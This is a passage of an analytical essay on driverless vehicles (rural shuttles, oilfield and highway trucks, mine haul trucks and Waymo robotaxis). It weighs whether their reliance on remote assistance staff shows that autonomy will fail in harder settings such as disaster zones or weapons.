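Triest and colleagues also tested a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a 1.4-kilometer course. When it estimated the terrain it couldn't see and planned cautiously, the vehicle made 80 percent fewer navigation errors and drove 5 percent faster. On a course that short, that could mean going from five errors to one.

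*PIVOT* (2026) tested a field robot five times on a route with four segments. In the woods, the robot drove 92.6 percent of the distance by itself, compared with 22.7 percent for a method based only on shape. Interventions fell from five to two in the woods and from three to one in a segment near buildings, but travel took about 20 minutes longer.

The shape-based method produced eight false alarms, while all three of the new method's interventions involved real problems, including a closed gate and a fallen branch. Stopping at a closed gate is correct, but it still counts as an intervention.

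Faster tests have simplified the problem in other ways. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size off-road vehicle drove at 5 meters per second (about 11 mph) with a safety driver inside. The terrain and obstacles were known in advance, so the experiment tested the vehicle's ability to follow a safe path but not to find one. The *AlphaTruck* vehicle drives at 6 to 10 meters per second (13 to 22 mph), but it is one fifth the size of a full-size vehicle.

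### Rural shuttles

The shuttle service goMARTI, short for Minnesota's Autonomous Rural Transportation Initiative, ran in Grand Rapids, a town of about 11,000 people. May Mobility supplied the vehicles, which drove on public roads at or near the speed limit. An operator always sat in the driver's seat, so the vehicles didn't depend on a remote agent when they had trouble. The operators also loaded passengers' wheelchairs, which the vehicles could not do themselves.

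Between October 2022 and the end of 2024, the shuttles covered about 225,000 miles. goMARTI's *MnDOT Final Report* (2025) lists two minor incidents, neither causing injury. A scooter rider ran into the back of one shuttle, and a driver rear-ended another that had stopped briefly at railroad tracks. The report describes both as unrelated to the automation.

The ADS did 30.5 percent of the driving in January 2023 and about 90 percent in most months of 2024. Some of that increase reflects the weather, because the lidar did not work below 0°F and the operator had to drive in severe cold.

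| Month | Days with snow | Lowest temperature | Share driven by the ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 15 | −10°F | 30.5% |
| March 2023 | 15 | 2°F | 69.5% |
| December 2023 | 14 | 7°F | 88.9% |
| March 2024 | 11 | 4°F | 92.6% |
| December 2024 | 9 | −19°F | 87.4% |

March and December 2023 make the fairest comparison, because they had almost the same number of snowy days and neither was too cold for the lidar. The automated driving system's share of the driving still rose by about 19 percentage points between them. May Mobility had improved how the vehicles steered around snowbanks, but the project had also made the driving easier by lowering winter speeds on side roads and favoring main roads that the city plowed first.

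If the shares refer to distance, the operators still drove almost 10,000 miles in 2024. They also kept the service running on days when the ADS could not drive. A driverless version would have had to shut down at 0°F, but goMARTI canceled service only at −22°F, the temperature limit of its cameras.

Grand Rapids tested the shuttles in cold and snow, but only on a mapped town network, which had 23 lane miles by the end. A University of Iowa project used a single rural route. According to ADS for Rural America's *Phase 6 Evaluation Report* (2024), the team drove the whole route in each of six phases over two years and tried to automate more of it each time. Because the route stayed the same, the phases are easier to compare than the figures in California's disengagement reports.

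### Trucks on highways

Aurora's trucks cross some very empty country, including the 600 miles between Fort Worth and El Paso, but they drive on paved highways with lane markings. They had passed 500,000 driverless miles by the fall of 2026, according to *Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026). Trucks serving some customers were each running at a rate of more than 225,000 miles a year, which at 60 mph is over ten hours every day.

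Some of these trucks had a person on board. Shortly after Aurora started driverless deliveries in the spring of 2025, the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to put observers back in the cabs because of concerns about prototype parts, Trucking Dive reports. In July 2026, Paccar said it still did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. SAE International's definition of driverless operation allows an observer who takes no part in the driving, so "driverless miles" can include miles with someone in the cab.

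Aurora disclosed that weather had limited its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time in 2025. In February 2026, it announced that it had validated its software for rain, fog and heavy wind. Aurora can also now map a new route after a single manual drive, with little further human work, which makes remote places cheaper to serve.

If an Aurora truck pulls over in west Texas because nobody has answered its help request, it could be a long way from a repair crew.

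OOIDA, a truckers' association, complained that mostly voluntary reporting leaves the public "in the dark" about the reliability of driverless vehicles, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but the complaint is fair for mileage and help requests. The mileage is also small. Even if Aurora's trucks had driven 500,000 miles without an injury crash, their true rate could be as high as six injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark for the city streets where Waymo operates is 3.77, and the rate on highways is probably lower.

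### Trucks on oilfield roads

Kodiak, another developer of driverless trucks, started with rougher roads and much lower speeds. Its trucks carry sand to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico for Atlas Energy Solutions. They drive on private roads shared with other vehicles. The first driverless haul, in 2024, averaged 10 mph and never exceeded 15, according to Truck Parts and Service's *Kodiak makes first driverless haul on Texas oilfield*. Other traffic on those roads averaged less than 20 mph.

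Such trucks can be dangerous even at low speed. Atlas and Kodiak have demonstrated a three-trailer truck that weighs more than 135 tons when loaded. At 15 mph, it would have about three times the kinetic energy of a 2.2-ton robotaxi at 65 mph.

Nobody rides in the cab of these Kodiak trucks. MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO* reports that they don't require a remote monitor either, although command center staff can watch them and field crews can service them on site. Kodiak (2025) also describes licensed truck drivers who take control remotely, using a steering wheel and pedals, in certain low-speed situations, such as when a police officer is using hand signals. On a highway trip from Dallas to Atlanta, remote driving would cover only about the first and last three minutes, according to Kodiak's technology chief in Transport Topics' *Kodiak Robotics Teams Up With Remote Driving Specialist Vay*.

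By March 31, 2026, Atlas's 28 trucks had delivered about 7,000 loads on 15 routes, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin*. They logged more than 23,500 driverless hours in the first quarter. That one quarter's total equals over three hours for every load delivered since 2024, so the hours probably include a lot of waiting. These figures show that the trucks do useful work, but they can't be used to calculate crashes or interventions per mile.

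MarketBeat (2025) reports that one software update cut the trucks' need for remote assistance by 53 percent. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the drop could be from 100 requests per 1,000 miles to 47, or from 10 to about 5. The figure also doesn't show whether the trucks failed more often without requesting help. Kodiak's *America needs autonomous trucks* lists potholes, puddles, ditches, dust storms and flash floods among the hazards the trucks manage, which at least shows that their routes are not simple test tracks.

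Atlas wants 100 trucks by mid-2027 and expects them to start using public roads early that year. FreightWaves' *Atlas grows Kodiak driverless truck fleet to 100 rigs* notes that the trucks can already handle two-way traffic. According to JPT, Aurora has a contract to haul sand on the basin's public roads with 30 trucks, each running up to 20 hours a day. If both companies published their interventions per mile, the figures would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the road surface and how much from public traffic.

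### Haul trucks in mines

Open-pit mines have the longest record of driverless hauling. Komatsu's driverless trucks entered commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008. Mining trucks can carry hundreds of tons at up to roughly 40 mph with nobody on board, on sites closed to the public.

The mine's operators handle much of what a robotaxi has to handle on its own. Other vehicles in the driverless area transmit their positions, so the trucks don't have to rely on their sensors alone to find them. Graders smooth the haul roads, water trucks keep down the dust, and the mine has its own wireless network. Staff in a control room, sometimes hundreds of miles away, assign routes and deal with trucks that have stopped.

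Mining companies tend to publicize how many tons their autonomous trucks move, but tonnage doesn't measure how often a person had to intervene. Even a very low intervention rate would partly reflect the controlled site. On a public dirt road, the same truck would encounter cars that don't transmit their positions and potholes that hadn't been repaired.

### Several kinds of difficulty

The table compares the commercial services and the Minnesota pilot with Waymo's robotaxis.

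| Service | On board | What remote staff do | Speed | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Passengers only | Advise | City to freeway | Yes |
| goMARTI | Operator in the driver's seat, and passengers | Operator on board takes over instead | At or near town limits | Yes |
| Aurora | Nobody, or an observer | Advise | Highway | Yes |
| Kodiak in the oilfield | Nobody | Assist, or drive at low speed | 10 mph average on the first haul | No, but other vehicles use the roads |
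| Mine haul trucks | Nobody | Assign routes and restart stopped trucks | Up to roughly 40 mph | No |

Kodiak's progress shows that rough roads are not always harder for driverless trucks than highways. Its trucks have run on oilfield roads with empty cabs since 2024. But as of December 1, 2026, the company was still preparing for its first driverless highway trips, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026). In November 2025, Kodiak rated its readiness for industrial sites at 100 percent and for long-haul driving at 78 percent. Kodiak AI (2026) told investors that the long-haul rating had risen to 91 percent by July 2026.

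A highway is much smoother than an oilfield road, but a truck at 65 mph has about 19 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 15 mph. It also can't stop as freely. On a quiet private road, a truck can usually stop and wait for advice when its software can't determine how to proceed, and the main consequence is a late delivery. The same stop could cause a rear-end crash on a highway or block an ambulance in a city.

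A robotaxi on a remote public road would face several difficulties at once that these services mostly face separately. It might have to drive at 50 mph without lane markings or a mobile signal, among traffic that the company doesn't control. goMARTI had an operator on board, Aurora drives on marked highways, and Kodiak's trucks drive on private roads. A passenger stranded in a Minnesota winter may not be able to wait several hours for a repair crew, as a load of sand can, so the company would need someone nearby who could reach the car quickly.

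## Does the need for remote staff show that autonomy will fail in harder settings?

Robotaxis work under fairly good conditions. The companies map the streets in detail, city networks usually keep the cars connected, and Waymo has been developing its technology since 2009. The cars still send requests for help to remote staff. An autonomous machine on a battlefield or in an earthquake zone would have worse maps, a worse connection and less testing, so it seems reasonable to trust it less.

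Robotaxis' use of remote staff does not by itself show that the software cannot cope. A car may request help because it is stuck or because a second opinion is easy to get.

### Who makes the argument

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, applies the argument to the military in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). She writes that no company operates "an actual self-driving car," because people either interpret scenes for the cars or take over the controls. Weapons move too fast for people to oversee them this way, so she concludes that countries that want AI in weapons have to test and certify it much more thoroughly, including on physical test ranges. She considers a ban impractical because the same AI has many civilian uses.

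She argues that weapons would lack a safeguard that robotaxis have, which is more convincing than arguing that AI will fail in weapons because robotaxis need help. Her argument applies best to fast weapons, because a missile can't stop and wait for an answer, though a slow ground robot sometimes can.

Cummings's crash data is weaker evidence. She attributes half of self-driving cars' crashes in California in 2023 to possible false detections, in which the car brakes for something that isn't there and the driver behind hits it. Only about 30 percent of human drivers' crashes involve being hit from behind, and she calls the difference a cause for concern.

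But being rear-ended can account for a larger share of robotaxis' crashes even if it happens to them less often than to human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are rear-ended in 30 of them. The IIHS researchers found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, which would mean 18 such crashes over the same distance. If the robotaxis also had 18 crashes of other kinds, compared with 70 for human drivers, they would be rear-ended in half of their crashes, compared with 30 percent for human drivers.

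She also cites tests in which GPT-4 did badly at spatial reasoning, but that model is now several generations old.

Her case for physical testing is stronger. She writes that developers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but these caused only 17 percent of the crashes. The more common problems emerged on real streets. A military that tested its weapons only in simulation could therefore discover their main faults in combat. This argument doesn't depend on whether robotaxis need remote staff.

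The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that if remote staff help often, the cars rely heavily on people, which undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff help, so the office couldn't confirm that they help often. Its report doesn't apply this argument to disaster response or weapons.

Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticized Waymo's school bus record, also expects robotaxis to need people for the foreseeable future, but he doesn't think that is inherently bad. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he writes that engineers had solved about 98 percent of the problem thirty years ago and have been working on the rest ever since. The rest is a long list of rare situations that the software hasn't learned to handle. He argues that companies can use people for these as long as the help is safe and costs less than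 the drivers it replaces.

Koopman's *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026) lists five steps that have to go right for remote assistance to work: the AI has to recognize the situation and reduce the risk, its call has to get through, a skilled person has to be free, that person has to understand the scene, and they have to have the authority to act. If each step worked 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would work about 95 percent of the time. If the call got through only 90 percent of the time, the overall success rate would fall to about 86 percent.

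An earthquake could disrupt several of these steps at once by damaging roads, cutting the network and making many cars request help at the same time. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings both want companies to need additional permits once their fleets reach a certain size, so that they have to show they can handle large-scale failures. This concern is about robotaxis caught in a disaster, but a rescue team that brought its own robots could also bring operators and a radio network.

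Cummings also sees robotaxi companies repeating mistakes the US military made when it began using drones, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026). The military still went on to use drones widely, which suggests that a technology can be useful even if its dependence on people makes it harder to run safely.

### Is requesting help a weakness?

Miller (2026) points out in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that human drivers get help too. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers, delivery drivers call to check whether they can use a loading zone, and truckers ask their fleet managers about severe weather. Nobody concludes from this that they can't drive. Miller argues that a car that detects when it can't interpret a situation is better designed than one that guesses or freezes.

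Interiano similarly compares Aurora's remote agents to the dispatchers who advise truck drivers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, but only because those dispatchers do more than Waymo's agents. An aircraft dispatcher follows a flight for its whole duration.

The comparison works less well for some of the questions the cars send. A taxi driver who can't reach the dispatcher can still usually tell whether a school bus has its lights flashing. Miller gives the example of a construction zone where some cones have fallen over. He expects a human driver to slow down, look at the other cones and traffic, and proceed, while the car contacts a remote agent. The car in this example needs help with the driving task.

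Miller also likens a help request to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant remains responsible for the answer. Koopman objects that a person who asks a friend is accountable for what happens next, but a machine can't be. He describes a case in San Francisco, probably the January 2024 incident with the moped rider, in which a remote agent told a Waymo that a red light was green and the car entered the intersection. Koopman thinks anyone whose input directly causes such an incident is in some sense a driver. His argument is a good reason to hold the company accountable for its agents' mistakes, but it doesn't show how the car would have performed without their help.

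Even a capable ADS can benefit from help. Suppose it makes the wrong decision in one of every 1,000 ambiguous scenes, and an agent who checks every scene catches nine in ten of these mistakes without adding any. The error rate falls to one in 10,000. The company would report more help requests than a competitor with an equally capable ADS that never requested help, but its cars would be safer.

That reply fits Waymo's account that its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed. Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen significantly, although this decline alone doesn't rule out a rise in silent failures.

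Waymo's crash record is the best evidence against the idea that needing remote staff shows autonomy will fail in harder settings. Its cars, with remote help included, have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Cummings argues that AI does not drive better than people, because all self-driving is currently "human-assisted driving." She is right that the figure describes the whole service. But agents take seconds to answer, and many collisions develop faster than that, so the software probably accounts for most of the reduction.

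It doesn't matter much to a passenger whether the robotaxi or its remote assistant is responsible for a safe trip. Koopman writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the question is whether the two are acceptably safe together. But in settings where the assistant may be unreachable, the robotaxi and the assistant need separate assessments.

### Ten times the requests, with a worse connection

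The earlier failure formula, f = s + h × e, can show what happens when a vehicle moves to a harder setting. All numbers here are illustrative.

This example again assumes that a city fleet sends 100 help requests per 1,000 miles, that one answer in 1,000 is wrong or late, and that there are 0.2 silent failures over the same distance. In the harder setting, the vehicles send ten times as many requests, and only 90 percent get through. If the ADS still overlooks about one in 500 difficult situations, silent failures also rise tenfold, to 2 per 1,000 miles.

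| Per 1,000 miles | City | Harder setting | Harder setting with unlimited, perfect staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help requests | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests that never reach anyone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong or late answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Silent failures | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

The company would need about nine times as many agents to answer the 900 requests that get through. Starting from Waymo's February 2026 ratio of 43 cars per agent, that would mean roughly five cars per agent. This might still be cheaper than putting a driver in every vehicle.

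However, even unlimited staff who never made a mistake would prevent only the 0.9 wrong or late answers. They couldn't answer the 100 requests that never reached them, and they wouldn't know about the two silent failures. Reducing both takes a better connection and better software.

Some of the 100 unanswered requests may not leave a vehicle stuck, since Waymo says its ADS resolves most of its questions by itself. If the vehicles resolved 90 of the 100, one would get stuck every 100 miles. That might only delay a load if the vehicle were a mining truck, but a patient could die if it were an ambulance.

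How the connection fails also matters. A connection that drops out for six seconds every minute is available 90 percent of the time, and a vehicle can usually wait for it to return. But if a tenth of the road has no signal, a vehicle that stops there stays cut off. If that tenth were also the roughest and produced half of all requests, 500 requests per 1,000 miles would go unanswered instead of 100.

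Staff who watched the vehicles continuously could catch some silent failures. If they caught half of those that happened while the vehicle was connected, the number would fall from 2 to 1.1. But watching is hard to do well. In an experiment Cummings described to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), people drove in a simulator for four hours, and their brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. Koopman estimates that a person who has to take over in a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or more to understand it. A vehicle going 25 mph travels about 500 meters in 45 seconds.

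The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a harder setting need not produce ten times as many requests. It can have rougher ground but less traffic. Kodiak's oilfield trucks and the haul trucks in mines already run with nobody on board, on sites where the operators control much of what the vehicles encounter.

### Are the cars autonomous?

Some people conclude from the existence of remote staff that the cars aren't autonomous at all. Others conclude that the cars are autonomous only in settings where people support them, or that their success there won't transfer to other settings.

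Whether the cars are autonomous depends largely on the definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that a "self-driving car" originally meant one that needed no driver, either on board or controlling it remotely, according to the Arizona Daily Star. He sees the San Francisco power cut as evidence against Waymo's claim to full autonomy. But Waymo's remote agents advise the cars and don't control them, so the cars might meet his definition. Level 4 also requires a car to be able to stop safely without help, but not to finish every trip.

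Testing the cars without remote help would be more informative than debating the word "autonomy". A company could stop its remote staff from answering the cars' requests for a week, with a safety driver in each car, and publish how many trips the cars finished, where they stopped and how often the drivers had to intervene.

The number of remote staff is a poor substitute for testing the cars in harder settings, because a rule change can alter it even if the cars stay the same. China's rule of one remote operator for every three cars partly reflected worries about taxi drivers' jobs, according to Human Progress, and regulators have since loosened it.

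In *Robotaxis Aren't as Autonomous as They Seem*, Bryan Reimer argues that the word "autonomous" draws policymakers' attention to the vehicle and away from the people and organizations that support it. His objection holds whichever definition of the word is used. A regulator who inspected only Waymo's cars before the power cut could have missed the shortage of answers from remote staff.

The evidence best fits the second conclusion, that the cars are autonomous within a domain that people support. The cars drive without advice most of the time and have a good crash record. But the support has gaps even within the domain that Waymo chose, which included the closed freeway lanes and the school buses, where the cars mostly didn't request help.

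WFTV (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said the data show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. Koopman's slides give the example of a stop sign, which can be on a post, on the side of a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand. Drivers have to respond differently to each, and a car that recognizes all three can still choose the wrong response.

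### Does success transfer?

Atlanta provides some evidence that success in one city carries over to another. The city has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, yet Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 5.4 million miles there with 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark. It also reports that its cars had no serious-injury crashes, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over that distance. That is much weaker evidence, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 30 percent chance of having none.

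In Atlanta, a Waymo also drove around a school bus, and another stopped in deep water. The cars' good performance in ordinary traffic had carried over to the city, but so had their trouble with rarer situations. Atlanta is mapped and has paved roads and mobile coverage, so its results don't show how the cars would perform without these.

Good performance with one software release may not even carry over to the next. Waymo's August 2025 update, for example, introduced the school bus defect. Koopman argued that new failures like this would undermine safety claims based on miles driven with earlier software.

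Freeways were a modest extension of Waymo's domain. The cars kept the same sensors, maps and remote agents, yet they repeatedly entered closed lanes. This is better evidence of how autonomy will perform in harder settings than the number of remote agents, because it shows how the same system performed in new conditions. But it doesn't show that every extension will fail. Waymo fixed some earlier problems, and its cars have had no school bus citations since March.

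### More help now or better software later

Miller argues that waiting for software that can handle every rare situation would mean waiting forever, while about 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Delaying any one service would lead to far fewer deaths than that, because a service can prevent crashes only on the miles it takes over from human drivers, and only if it drives them more safely.

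Suppose a company is considering a new setting where it would drive 10 million miles in a year, and human drivers there have serious-injury crashes at the same rate as in Waymo's cities. If Waymo's record carried over, the service would prevent about two such crashes. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it would be ten times as dangerous as human drivers. The expected benefit is then

0.9 × 2 = 1.8

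crashes prevented, and the expected harm is

0.1 × (21 − 2.1) ≈ 1.9

additional crashes. A fairly small chance of a bad outcome cancels out the whole benefit. In a comment on Koopman's school bus article, a reader favored whichever approach saves more lives overall, even if the cars do worse in some rare cases. That is a sensible standard, but a company can't apply it until it knows roughly how its cars perform in the new setting.

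A small trial can reduce the uncertainty quickly. A fleet with ten times the human benchmark crash rate would have about four injury crashes in 100,000 miles, compared with 0.07 at Waymo's rate in its current cities. A safety driver in each car could prevent most of the crashes, and the company could study why the drivers intervened. A trial of this size would show whether the cars were far more dangerous than human drivers, but not whether they were slightly safer or slightly more dangerous.

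Remote help is a good way to expand the conditions in which a vehicle can operate if the vehicle can recognize trouble, stop safely and reach someone, but it works poorly for failures the vehicle doesn't detect. In June 2026, Waymo added remote assistance for cars that enter construction zones, along with better software, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman accuses the industry of using the idea of remote assistance to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. That is harsh given Waymo's good crash record on city streets, but the concern is reasonable for a setting where the company has no such record.

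The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025) says that driverless trucks are a less attractive investment if a company has to pay someone to sit in each one. Aurora put observers back in its trucks in 2025, but insisted that they weren't necessary for safety. Waymo has a strong reason to return to freeways, because waiting is expensive. Koopman told The New York Times that airport trips are a huge fraction of the value the company can unlock, and that those trips really need freeways.

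Companies also have an incentive to reduce remote help. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the human intervention rate to be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed. Koopman warns that pressure to minimize requests can make cars less safe, because a car may fail to request help when it should. A company entering a harder setting could let its cars request help freely at first, and look for failures in recordings of trips where the car didn't request help. If it found few, it could gradually reduce the help.

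If a vehicle can't stop safely or contact anyone in time, remote help can't make up for software that isn't ready. The company or the military would have to keep a person on board, show on a test range that the software works, or wait.
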